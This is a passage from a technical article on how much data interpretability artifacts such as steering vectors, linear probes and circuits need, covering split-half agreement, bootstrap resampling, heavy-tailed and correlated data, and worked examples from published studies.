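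These curves are hard to judge on linear axes. A 1/√n curve falls steeply and then seems to level off at a point that depends on where the plot ends. If the plot ends at 100 examples, the curve seems to flatten after about 20. If it ends at 10,000 and the vertical axis is rescaled to match, the curve has exactly the same shape and seems to flatten after about 2,000.

Cosines have a similar problem because they can't exceed 1. Raising the cosine between independent fits from 0.90 to 0.99 takes eleven times as much data, although it looks like a small final step on the plot. Plotting 1 minus the cosine on logarithmic axes is clearer. Once the cosine is close to 1, this quantity is roughly c²/n, so the line has slope −1.

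### Comparing a subset with the fit that contains it

Researchers often judge convergence by comparing fits on small subsets with the fit on all the data. This makes the subsets look too good, because the full fit contains the same examples and therefore some of the same errors. If the subset has n of the N examples, its error and the full fit's error have an expected dot product of T/N, where disjoint samples would have zero. The expected dot product of the two fits is therefore S + T/N, and dividing by their lengths gives

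cosine between subset and full fit ≈ √((S + T/N)/(S + T/n))

At n = N the cosine is 1 however noisy the data is, because the fit is being compared with itself. If the data contains no signal, S is zero and the formula becomes √(n/N), so a fit to half of a pure-noise dataset has a cosine of 0.71 with the fit to the whole.

In a case with some signal, where S = 1, T = 500 and N = 500, the full fit has a cosine of only 0.71 with the target, and two disjoint halves have a cosine of only 0.33 with each other. Yet a subset of 250 examples has a cosine of 0.82 with the full fit, which might wrongly suggest that the vector has nearly settled.

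Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared steering vectors in this way for 36 behaviours. For each behaviour, Braun drew random subsets of 15 to 150 contrast pairs from a set of 500 and compared their vectors with the vector from all 500. Most behaviours passed 0.95 at 150 pairs, where pure noise would score 0.55. If q is the squared cosine between subset and full fit, rearranging the formula gives

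c² = (1 − q)/(q/n − 1/N)

A behaviour at exactly 0.95 has a c² of about 24, so its 150-pair vector has a cosine of about 0.93 with the population target. The overlap has little effect here, and Braun's conclusion that about 150 pairs are enough for most of these behaviours still holds after the correction.

The distance between the two fits also understates the error. The expected squared distance is T/n − T/N, while the true squared error is T/n. The distance is therefore about 5% too small at n = N/10, which is usually tolerable, and 29% too small at n = N/2.

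The overlap also makes it unreliable to declare convergence once the distance between the average of the first n examples and the final average falls below the difference between two disjoint halves. The squared distance is T/n − T/N and the squared difference between the halves is 4T/N. These are equal when 1/n = 5/N, or n = N/5. Because T cancels, the curves cross at this point for every artifact, and the crossing gives no information about precision. With 500 prompts, they cross at about prompt 100, whether the final average is accurate to 1% or consists entirely of noise.

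A separate reference sample avoids the overlap. If the reference is an average of M other examples, the expected squared distance is T/n + T/M. As n grows, the curve flattens toward T/M only because the reference has its own error, which the researcher can estimate and subtract.

### Heavy tails

The formula T/n holds for any finite variance, but it describes an average over many repetitions of the study. When extreme examples are rare but not negligible (heavy tails), most samples have a smaller error than the formula predicts and a few have a much larger one. For example, a prompt with enormous derivatives may be missing from both halves. The halves then agree closely, even though another thousand prompts might include one and shift the average.

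Lugosi and Mendelson show how much weaker the guarantees become for heavy-tailed data. If the data is normally distributed and a single number has standard deviation σ, the error of the average exceeds about 3.3σ/√n only once in 1,000 samples. If we know only that the variance is finite, the best guarantee for the average at the same confidence is about 32σ/√n. When the variance is infinite, no method can guarantee the 1/√n rate. If we know only that the average of |x − μ|^1.5 is finite, the best achievable bound falls as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times the data. Ellis and Sijtsma construct a related case in which reliability never reaches 1 because the questions' error variances are too heavy-tailed. They consider it unrealistic for tests, whose scores usually have a fixed minimum and maximum, but derivatives have no such limits.

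One remedy is the median of means, which divides the data into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. An extreme example can then spoil only its own block. In the once-in-1,000 case, this improves the guarantee from 32σ/√n to about 15σ/√n. On well-behaved data, however, the median of means can need about 57% more examples to match the precision of the plain average. For vectors, a practical version takes the point with the smallest total distance to the block averages.

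For lenses, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that derivatives from individual prompts and positions are sometimes heavy-tailed enough for the choice of estimator to matter. Gurnee and colleagues tried five versions of the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with means and with medians, and found fairly consistent performance. This is reassuring about the lens's usefulness, but it doesn't show how precise the matrix is. Taking the median of each matrix entry can also change the population quantity being estimated, since the median and mean differ when the derivatives are skewed.

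### Correlated examples and drifting data

The derivation dropped the products eᵢ·eⱼ because independent errors average out. Tokens from the same document often have related errors, and then these products remain. Suppose each document supplies m tokens, and the errors of two tokens from the same document have an expected dot product of ρT. The expected squared error becomes

(T/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

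With 1,000 documents, 100 tokens from each and a ρ of only 0.05, the multiplier is 5.95, so the 100,000 tokens are equivalent to about 17,000 independent ones. Taking more tokens from the same documents can never raise that figure above 20,000, so a curve of error against tokens flattens. Adding documents restores the slope of −1/2. The n in the law should therefore be the number of resampling units, such as documents.

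Splitting documents between the halves makes the error estimate too low, as does having the same speakers in both halves. Diederichs and Karplus work out the corresponding effect on the estimated correlation with the truth. Positively correlated errors in the two halves push the estimate up. Errors that also correlate with the true values push it down, and the two effects can cancel. In crystallography, a detector that underestimates strong signals produces both effects.

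The estimate can also be too pessimistic. Diederichs and Karplus give the example of radiation damage that makes one of two measurements too high and the other too low. The halves disagree, but their average is close to the truth. Something similar happens if a researcher splits a corpus by date and the text changes over time. If the early half converges to μ + δ and the late half to μ − δ, they differ by 2δ even with unlimited data, while the full fit converges to μ.

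A random split hides this drift because both halves contain the same mixture of early and late text. The split correctly estimates the sampling error for that mixture, but an artifact applied only to recent text would still be off by δ. Running averages over unshuffled data can also mislead, because the curve may flatten within one source and start moving again when the next source begins. Shuffling the data isolates the sampling error, and comparing consecutive blocks in their original order reveals the drift.

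### Fits that are not averages

With enough data, a probe with a single optimum behaves much like an average, because each example shifts the weights slightly and the total shift is close to the sum of these small shifts. With too little data, this approximation can fail. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 6,000 examples with 4,096 coordinates each. Each half has 3,000 examples, fewer than the number of coordinates, so its classes are almost certainly separable, while those of the full dataset may not be. Fitting each half is then a different kind of problem from fitting the full dataset, and the usual correction may be far off.

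Penalties on large weights can cause a subtler mismatch. Some software adds the penalty to the loss summed over examples, so the same setting counts twice as heavily relative to the data when the dataset is half as large. The half-fits then have a different population target from the full fit. Halving the penalty for the half-fits removes the mismatch.

The law also fails for sparse dictionaries when different training runs converge to different solutions. If the solutions differ by an expected squared distance G after feature matching, the squared difference between two fits on n examples each is roughly 2T/n + G. The curve therefore flattens at √G as n grows, and half the difference between the two fits no longer estimates the sampling error.

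### Floors

A curve also flattens if the researcher measures error against something other than the population target, such as a lens fitted on another corpus. If the squared distance between that reference and the population target is B², the expected squared error is

T/n + B²

Suppose B is 20% of the target's length. With the 6,250 contrast pairs in the table above, the sampling error is 10% and the total error is 22.4%. Quadrupling the data halves the sampling error but reduces the total only to 20.6%.

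To separate the two parts, the researcher can plot the squared error against 1/n. The points should fall on a line with slope T and intercept B². The difference between two fits to disjoint samples is a useful check because B cancels in the subtraction. If that difference keeps falling as 1/√n while the distance to the reference levels off, the remaining gap is systematic error relative to that reference. If both curves level off, the more likely causes are repeated sampling from the same documents or training runs that reach different solutions.

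## Bootstrap resampling

Splitting the data halves the sample size, so the researcher has to infer the error of the full fit. The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, keeps the sample at full size by drawing from the existing data with replacement:

1. Draw N units at random from the N available, putting each one back before the next draw. Some units then appear several times and others not at all.
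2. Refit the artifact on this resample with the same settings.
3. Compare the refit with the full fit, or record any readout of interest.
4. Repeat many times and keep all the results.

The bootstrap assumes that refits differ from the full fit roughly as the full fit differs from its population target. For an average, this is nearly exact. The full fit has an expected squared error of T/N, where T is the variance of a single example, and the expected squared distance between a refit and the full fit is about the same.

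A single split gives one number, whereas the bootstrap gives a distribution for anything computed from a refit, such as a probe's accuracy or the cosine between two concepts. The central 95% of the values serves as a 95% confidence interval. One or two hundred resamples are usually enough to estimate a standard deviation. An interval needs closer to 1,000, because with 100 its endpoints depend on the two or three most extreme refits at each end.

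The bootstrap requires refitting probes and sparse dictionaries on each resample. Probes are quick to refit once the activations are stored, but few researchers have the compute to train a sparse dictionary 100 times. Averages only need reweighting, although storing a separate Jacobian matrix for each of 1,000 prompts takes about 67 GB per layer when the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Storing the sums for 50 groups of 20 prompts and resampling the groups takes a twentieth of the space. Like a split, the bootstrap misses rare extreme prompts that aren't in the dataset.

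Repeated random splits resemble bootstrap resampling, but they don't measure how much a result would change with new contrast pairs. When Said and colleagues average over 100 splits, all 100 values come from the same pairs, so their spread reflects only how much the result depends on the division. The same is true of the random subsets that Braun drew without replacement from 500 pairs.

To get an interval for the split-half agreement, the researcher can resample the units and then split each resample. All copies of a unit must go into the same half, since otherwise even pure noise gives an average cosine of about 0.33. Keeping the copies together makes the resampled agreements too low, because duplicates add no information. For example, an agreement of 0.80 would typically come out near 0.67. Only the spread of the resampled agreements is therefore useful.

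### Drawing whole units

The bootstrap needs the same resampling units as a split. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) compares the vectors of mathematical structures, such as groups and rings, with the relations between those structures. Many of the statistics concern pairs of structures, and two pairs that share a structure both depend on that structure's texts. Gangloff therefore uses a cluster bootstrap, which draws structures and recomputes each statistic on all the pairs among them. Drawing pairs individually would make the resamples too similar and the intervals too narrow.

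In the earlier example with 1,000 documents of 100 tokens each, a bootstrap that resampled individual tokens would give intervals too narrow by a factor of √5.95, or about 2.4.

The order of trials can also matter. *Geometric Reliability of Neural Population Codes* (2026) uses a bootstrap to estimate how well two halves of a brain recording should agree. The resampling preserves the dependence between neurons but not the order of the trials. If the responses drift during a session, losing that order can raise the expected agreement above the agreement between real halves.

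### Why bootstrap cosines need their own scale

A refit and the full fit share data, so their cosine is higher than the cosine between two independent fits. Let the full fit be x̄ and the refit x̄ + d, where d is the error that resampling adds. The full fit has an expected squared length of S + T/N, where S is the squared length of the target. Given the data, d averages to zero and has an expected squared length of about T/N. The dot product of the two fits is therefore S + T/N on average, and the squared length of the refit is S + 2T/N. Dividing by the lengths gives

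cosine between refit and full fit ≈ √((S + T/N)/(S + 2T/N))

If the data contains no signal, S is zero and the cosine is √(1/2), or about 0.71. Without signal, the cosine between the full fit and a fit on a random half of the data is also 0.71, so both comparisons have the same scale.

Calling the bootstrap cosine b and rearranging gives a split-half cosine of 2b² − 1 and a full-sample reliability of 2 − 1/b²:

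| Refit with full fit | Half with half | Two independent full-sized fits | Full fit with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Convergence is poor even at a bootstrap cosine of 0.80, which corresponds to a cosine of only 0.28 between the two halves and an angle of 49 degrees between the full fit and its target.

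The cosine between two refits is about b², or 0.5 for pure noise. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026), which studies a weather model, instead compares each principal component with the mean of 1,000 refitted components. Averaging the refits removes nearly all the variation between them, so a mean-difference vector would score about 0.9995 on this comparison even if it were pure noise. Principal components are not averages, but averaging their refits also cancels much of the variation, so a high score is weak evidence of stability.

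### How probes differ from averages

The table may not hold for probes. A large resample contains about 63% of the original examples, and the rest of its draws are duplicates. *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) explains that the error of logistic regression and similar models grows with the ratio of coordinates to examples, which duplicates effectively raise. With half as many coordinates as examples, the ratio rises from 0.5 to about 0.79, so the refits are noisier than the full fit and the bootstrap overstates the error.

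Like a half-fit, a bootstrap refit may even be a different kind of problem from the full fit. A flat boundary can almost always separate randomly labelled classes if there are fewer than about twice as many examples as coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, that limit is about 8,200 examples. A resample of 10,000 examples contains only about 6,300 distinct ones, which is below the limit, while the full dataset is above it.

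In *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, El Karoui and Purdom (2016) found the same problem in linear regression, even when the goal was only a correct confidence interval for one coefficient. Resampling whole examples gave intervals so wide that they were nearly useless. The other common method, which keeps the inputs and resamples the prediction errors, gave intervals that were too narrow. With half as many coordinates as examples, its 95% intervals missed the true value about 20% of the time. El Karoui and Purdom propose corrections, but these depend on assumptions about how the data arose.

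When coordinates far outnumber examples, a bootstrap cosine can instead make a probe look too stable. Duplicate examples don't affect a probe trained to the widest-margin direction, so a refit resembles a fit on a random 63% of the data. If the example vectors are orthogonal and equally long, and the labels are meaningless, the refit and the full fit have a cosine of √0.63, about 0.80. A strong penalty on the weights makes the probe behave like a mean difference, which brings the cosine for pure noise back to 0.71. Running the same bootstrap on shuffled labels measures this baseline directly.

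### Directions for moral concepts

These baselines matter for *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which trained probes for six moral categories, including care, fairness and loyalty, on the language model OLMo-2 1B. Each probe had 2,048 weights and was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, each pairing a moral sentence with a matched neutral one. Reblitz-Richardson refit each probe on 200 resamples of its pairs and called its direction stable if the refits' average cosine similarity with the full fit exceeded 0.8.

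In the first six layers, the averages were mostly between 0.74 and 0.80, which corresponds to split-half cosines of 0.10 to 0.28. In the later layers, nearly all the directions passed the threshold. In a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, the values ranged from 0.72 to 0.85, and 110 of 192 directions passed. Even 0.85 corresponds to a split-half cosine of only 0.45, and the true agreement is lower if the baseline for these probes is nearer 0.80 than 0.71.

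Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes for dilemmas in which two moral categories conflict, using 16 pairs each, 50 resamples and a threshold of 0.7. Of 240 directions, 239 passed. But a mean difference computed from pure noise would score about 0.71, so passing this threshold is not evidence of stability.

The probes still classified held-out sentences almost perfectly. This is possible despite the instability because, with so many coordinates, many different directions can separate the same few sentences. The instability also doesn't undermine the main result that the six directions share a common component. At layer 7, their average cosine with each other is 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts. Independent errors push such cosines towards zero, so the true overlap is probably larger. Finer claims, such as which two categories are closest, are less certain.

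In the same study, the 95% bootstrap interval for the average cosine at layer 7 is 0.22 to 0.25, which excludes the measured value of 0.26. Resampling shifted the interval down because refits contain more noise than the full fit, which lowers their cosines with each other. A standard correction reflects the interval around the measured value, which here gives roughly 0.27 to 0.30.

Reblitz-Richardson also computed mean-difference directions in the 7B model from 30 published vignettes, five per category, and compared them with those from the original dataset. The cosines were between 0.07 and 0.21. Five vignettes give a noisy estimate, and the two datasets may also have different population mean differences, so the low cosines could come from sampling error, the change of dataset, or both.

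### Large samples and subspaces

With enough data, a high bootstrap cosine is almost guaranteed. In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) trained a model on molecules written as strings of symbols, then used linear regression to find directions for chemical properties in its 256-dimensional internal representation. They refitted each direction on 100 resamples of the training set, which had about 635,000 molecules. The median cosine between the refitted directions and the direction from the full training set was close to 1 for nearly every property.

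That is about 2,500 molecules per coordinate, whereas the moral probes had 64 sentences for 2,048 coordinates. Elabid and colleagues warn that a direction this stable can still be confounded. Many of their directions overlapped with directions for superficial features of the string, such as its length. The researchers then removed the part of each property that these features could predict and refitted the directions. The new directions were also very stable, but they still overlapped with the superficial features more than random directions did.

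For subspaces, researchers can compare the angles between refits. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that make Llama-3 8B answer in Hindi or Spanish by default. They resampled by meaning, so the English, Hindi and Spanish versions of a prompt stayed together. They refit the subspace on each resample, averaged the squared cosines of the angles between each pair of refits, and took the median over pairs. Squaring changes the scale again, so pure noise would score about 0.25 for a single averaged direction.

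Saha and colleagues report a bootstrap stability of 0.91 for their full method and 0.22 for randomly chosen features. The same column lists 0.18 for asking the model to answer in the language, which involves no subspace. The score must therefore include something besides angles, and can't be converted into a split-half agreement.

### Circuits

The bootstrap also works when the result is a set rather than a vector. Méloux and colleagues applied it to circuits, represented as sets of edges (connections between model components). They used three tasks, including completing a sentence with the right name, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each dataset, they drew 100 resamples and reran the whole discovery procedure on each. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either.

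The index averaged 0.561 and ranged from 0.33 for one Llama model on a task about comparing years to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement would qualify, out of the eight combinations of model and task in their results table. For Llama-3.2-1B on the names task, the average was 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.33, so a single pair of refits could have led to almost any conclusion about stability.

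Méloux and colleagues traced the variation through the procedure. On GPT-2 small, they measured each edge's exact effect by intervening on it for one input at a time, and found that the standard deviation across inputs was about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, a faster approximation based on gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They argue that the last steps, averaging the scores over the dataset and keeping the highest-scoring edges, turn small fluctuations into different circuits.

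The selection step probably matters most. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 inputs reduces the relative error to 10%, which is enough to rank clearly important edges. Edges near the cut-off can still swap places. Circuits in one Llama model had between 3 and 33 edges, depending on the task and settings, and at that size a few swaps can noticeably lower the Jaccard index. For example, two ten-edge circuits that share eight edges have an index of 0.67.

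Circuits from newly generated datasets agreed better, at 0.790. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. But new datasets also have sampling error. For averages, two fits on new datasets differ about as much as two bootstrap refits of the same size. The two sets of runs may also have differed in other ways. On the names task with Llama-3.2-1B, circuits from resampled data gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets.

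A bootstrap measures only the variation that its resampling and refitting reproduce. Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the settings, such as whether to combine scores by sum or median. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, some of the resulting circuits had a Jaccard index below 0.1 with the median circuit. A bootstrap with fixed settings would not have revealed this variation.

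## How much data steering vectors and probes need

The number of examples an artifact needs depends mainly on c, the relative error of a single example. For steering vectors, published results are detailed enough to estimate c, and one or two hundred contrast pairs are usually enough for steering. Probes are harder to summarise, because a probe can classify new text well after a few dozen examples even though training it on a different sample would give very different weights.

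### Steering vectors

The most detailed evidence comes from Braun, whose subset comparison on Llama 2 7B Chat suggested that about 150 contrast pairs are enough for most of the 36 behaviours. With 100 pairs, the vectors for most behaviours already had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vectors computed from 500 pairs, which included the same 100.

Some behaviours converged much faster than others, depending on how well their individual pairs agreed. Let a be the average cosine between the steering vector s and the activation difference of a single pair. Since s is the mean of the differences, their average dot product with s is ‖s‖². If the differences all have about the same length ℓ, as they roughly do in these datasets, then a = ‖s‖/ℓ. The variance of a single difference is ℓ² − ‖s‖², and dividing it by ‖s‖² gives

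c² = 1/a² − 1

Braun reports that a typical difference is about twice as long as the steering vector for the behaviours that steer best, and more than four times as long for those that steer worst. The law then predicts the following:

| Behaviours | a | c² | Pairs for a cosine of 0.95 with the target | Pairs for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest to steer | 0.5 | 3 | 28 | 300 |
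| Hardest to steer | below 0.25 | above 15 | more than 139 | more than 1,500 |

This estimate needs one pass through the data and no splitting. However, a would also be about 1/√n for n pairs of pure noise, or 0.06 for 250 pairs, so the formula is useful only when a is well above that.

Sampling error explains little of the difference in steering success. Braun steered with vectors from 250 pairs, which have a cosine of 0.97 with their population targets even when c² is 15. A more likely cause is that a steering vector shifts every activation in the same direction. If the pairs in a dataset point in very different directions, no single shift suits most inputs, and adding pairs only makes the average more precise. Steering moved about a third of the test questions across all the datasets away from the wanted answer, with a range of 3% to 50% for individual datasets.

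Agreement between examples predicts steering success in newer models too. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 datasets. Its signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of the positive and negative activations. This ratio would equal 1/c² if the two members of a pair were unrelated, but real pairs share a question, so some of the variance cancels in the subtraction and 1/c² is larger than the ratio. The ratio correlated at 0.76 with steerability, which is how much the model's preference for the wanted answer rises per unit of steering strength.

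Bhattarai and Alhanai also generated artificial activations from known features. In these data, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. The 1/√n law predicts a close relationship, since that cosine is about 1/√(1 + c²/n). The other features average out to zero, so the population target is the true direction. The experiment therefore shows that the ratio tracks sampling error, but it could not have revealed systematic error.

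### Prompt formats and steering strength

The population target also depends on the prompt format. Braun compared seven formats, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviours in different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, with the highest values between very similar formats. Each vector came from 250 pairs, so sampling error can't explain a cosine of 0.07.

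On average, all seven formats steered about equally well. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one format were usually hard with the others. Results for individual questions agreed much less, and for some pairs of formats they were negatively correlated. Two vectors can therefore have the same average effect while changing different answers.

Formats with an instruction but no answer converged fastest. Most behaviours passed 0.95 with 10 pairs, which implies a c² of about 1.1 or less. These formats probably converge quickly because the instruction changes the activations in much the same way in every pair, which lengthens the mean difference without adding variance. They steered no better than the others, so fast convergence is not a good reason to choose a format.

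Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured how steering quality changed with dataset size for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits and impressions of public figures. GPT-4.1 scored the generated text. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low steering strengths. With more examples, the behaviour kept getting stronger as steering strength increased, and the text stayed coherent up to higher strengths. They plot this result for one behaviour, a vegan persona.

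Part of the effect may come from the length of the vectors. Sampling error makes a vector from a small sample longer on average, so the same steering strength pushes the activations further, with the extra push in random directions. Bas and Novak found that the raw difference shrank as they added examples. Rescaling the vectors to the same length before comparing sample sizes would remove this part of the effect.

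Their 200 examples per behaviour also come from only ten prompts (five for the behaviour and five against it), each combined with 20 questions. Adding more questions can't average out the peculiarities of those ten prompts.

Across the 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between steering success and the separation of the positive and negative examples. This may not contradict the signal-to-noise result, because they didn't divide the separation by the noise, and a large separation can still be noisy. They also scored free text, whereas Bhattarai and Alhanai measured preferences between fixed answers.

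### Why accurate probes can have unstable weights

Suppose two coordinates of the activation vector are nearly equal in every text. A probe with a weight of 1 on one coordinate and 0 on the other gives almost the same output if the weights are swapped, but the two weight vectors are at right angles. The solution that training reaches can then depend on small chance differences in the sample.

Having more coordinates than examples makes this worse. With 200 examples and 4,096 coordinates, at least 3,896 independent directions are perpendicular to every training activation. Adding any of them to the weights doesn't change any training prediction, so many different planes separate the classes equally well.

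The regulariser, usually a penalty on large weights, determines which of these planes is fitted. Ridge penalises the squared weights and returns a combination of the training examples, so new examples give new weights. Lasso penalises the absolute weights and sets most of them to zero. If two coordinates are nearly equal, lasso tends to keep only the one that happens to fit the sample slightly better. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* (Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues, 2017) similarly gives correlated inputs, high dimensionality and weak signals as reasons why the weights of brain-imaging classifiers are hard to interpret.

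Weights can be less stable than predictions even with plenty of data. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, and their means differ by δ, the ideal weights are Σ⁻¹δ. If Σ is known, the sampling error of the mean difference from n examples is proportional to √(v/n) along a principal direction of Σ with variance v. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides this error by v, so the error of the weights along that direction is proportional to 1/√(vn).

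Mean-difference vectors therefore have the largest errors along directions where activations vary most, and probe weights have the largest errors where activations vary least. The error of the weights is 100 times as large along a direction with variance 0.01 as along one with variance 100. But the standard deviation of the activations is 100 times smaller along the low-variance direction, so the two errors affect the probe's scores equally. The cosine between two sets of weights can be low mainly because they differ along directions that hardly affect the output.

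Good separation on the training data is not evidence of a good direction. Braun found that activations for hard-to-steer behaviours overlapped along the mean difference but barely overlapped along a logistic probe's weights. However, Braun tested the probe on the same 1,000 activations used to train it. With 4,096 coordinates, a probe could separate those activations even with shuffled labels.

Earlier studies suggested that logistic weights are better for detecting a behaviour and mean differences are better for steering it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The pattern held for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, but it reversed for sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the reversal partly to the data.

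### Split-half tests in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have studied this problem for longer, because they often treat a model's weights as a map of which brain regions matter. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) addresses a problem that remains even when the weights are stable. Suppose one coordinate contains sentiment plus message length, and another contains only length. The best sentiment probe subtracts the length coordinate from the first, so it gives the length coordinate a large weight even though that coordinate contains no information about sentiment.

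The Haufe transform converts the weights into an activation pattern, which is the covariance of each coordinate with the model's output. In this example, the output is sentiment alone, so the pattern is zero for the length coordinate if sentiment and length are unrelated.

Tian and Zalesky measured the split-half agreement of both weights and patterns in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity* (2021). They predicted traits from 70,500 functional connections, each the correlation between activity in two brain regions. They drew 400 unrelated people, trained a model on each half, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows the average results for crystallised intelligence, measured with a vocabulary test, and for sex. Accuracy is the correlation between predictions and true values in the other half. Kernel ridge is a version of ridge based on the similarity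 between people's scans.

| Trait and method | Accuracy | Agreement of weights | Agreement of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, lasso | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Intelligence, ridge | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Intelligence, kernel ridge | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Sex, lasso | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Sex, ridge | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Sex, kernel ridge | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The three methods predicted intelligence about equally well, but their weights differed greatly in stability. Refitting lasso or ridge on the same people gave an agreement above 0.99, so the instability came from the choice of people. Patterns agreed better than weights in five of the six rows, but their agreement varied more from split to split. When ridge predicted intelligence, the standard deviation of the agreement was 0.04 for weights and 0.18 for patterns.

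Many studies instead compare weights across cross-validation folds, but Tian and Zalesky show that this inflates the agreement. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their people. With that much overlap, even two averages of pure noise would have a cosine of 0.89.

*Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability* (Chen, Ooi and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger sample of 5,260 children to predict 36 behavioural measures. Each split kept children from the same scanning site in the same half. With about 2,600 children per half, agreement between the patterns averaged 0.75 for cognitive measures, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health. The raw weights were still unreliable.

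Kernel ridge had an agreement of 0.39 with 200 people, from which the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.89 for a sample 13 times as large. Chen and colleagues measured a lower value, 0.75, but they studied children, used different tests, and had at most 20 minutes of scanning per person instead of about an hour.

The two studies also differ on how accuracy relates to reliability. Tian and Zalesky reported that finer maps of the brain gave more accurate predictions but less reliable weights. Chen and colleagues found that the behaviours they could predict more accurately had more reliable patterns. Within one type of behaviour, however, a more accurate regression method did not consistently give more reliable patterns. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for a split-half test of its direction.

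For a probe with two classes, the Haufe transform often recovers the mean difference δ, which is simpler to compute directly. Multiplying the ideal weights Σ⁻¹δ by the covariance of the activations gives a vector in the direction of δ. The same happens if the probe's outputs match its training labels exactly, as is common when coordinates far outnumber examples. The activations' covariance with the output is then their covariance with the label, which is proportional to δ.

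A strong ridge penalty shrinks the parts of the weight vector that lie in low-variance directions. This can raise the agreement between halves, but it also changes the population target.

### How many examples a probe needs to classify well

Someone who only wants to monitor a model may not care whether a probe's weights are stable. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote sets of 600 labelled conversations for each concept. For each training-set size, Checkervarty trained probes on eight random subsets and tested them on 14 other datasets.

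The table shows AUROC averaged over the four generators, whose prompts described the kinds of conversation in the test data. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Training examples | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
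| 170 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 350 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 590 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k is its steepness. The half-gain size m is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its total improvement. The median m was 22 for high-stakes and harmful, and 164 for instruction.

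The values for individual curves are very uncertain, because each fit estimates four parameters from six or seven sample sizes. Of the 492 curves, 68 were flat and had no half-gain size. For 143 of the other 424, the 95% interval for m spanned more than a factor of ten.

Even these intervals may be too narrow. Subsets of 590 from the same 600 conversations are almost identical, so the differences between them reflect little of the sampling error. The order of the three concepts is better established, because it also held for three smaller models and for real conversations.

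Instruction probes might need more data because the concept is harder to detect. To test this, Checkervarty divided the training data into kinds of conversation, one for each test dataset. If a probe trained only on the kind in its test, the median half-gain size was similar for all three concepts:

| Concept | Same kind as the test | All kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 | 8 |
| Harmful | 7 | 18 |
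| Instruction | 11 | 117 |

The difference comes mostly from coverage, which is how much examples of one kind help a probe recognise other kinds. Examples of unjustified refusals barely help a probe recognise answers that contradict a source document, so most of a mixed instruction dataset helps little with any one test. High-stakes examples of one kind help almost as much with other kinds as with their own. On a logarithmic scale, coverage accounts for 79% of the gap between instruction and the other two concepts with generated conversations, and 66% with real ones.

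Checkervarty turns this into a rough rule for planning. The researcher trains a probe on one kind, tests it on the others, and calls the typical AUROC t. With K kinds, the mixed dataset needs about

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − t)

times as many examples as a single kind. The multiplier is 1 if examples transfer perfectly (t = 1) and K if they don't transfer at all (t = 0.5).

For real instruction data, K is 6 and t is 0.59, so the multiplier is 5.1. A single kind has a half-gain size of 17, so the rule predicts 87 examples, close to the measured 75. For generated instruction data, the rule predicts about 33, but the measured value is 117. The rule is therefore better for deciding which concepts need more data than for setting an exact sample size.

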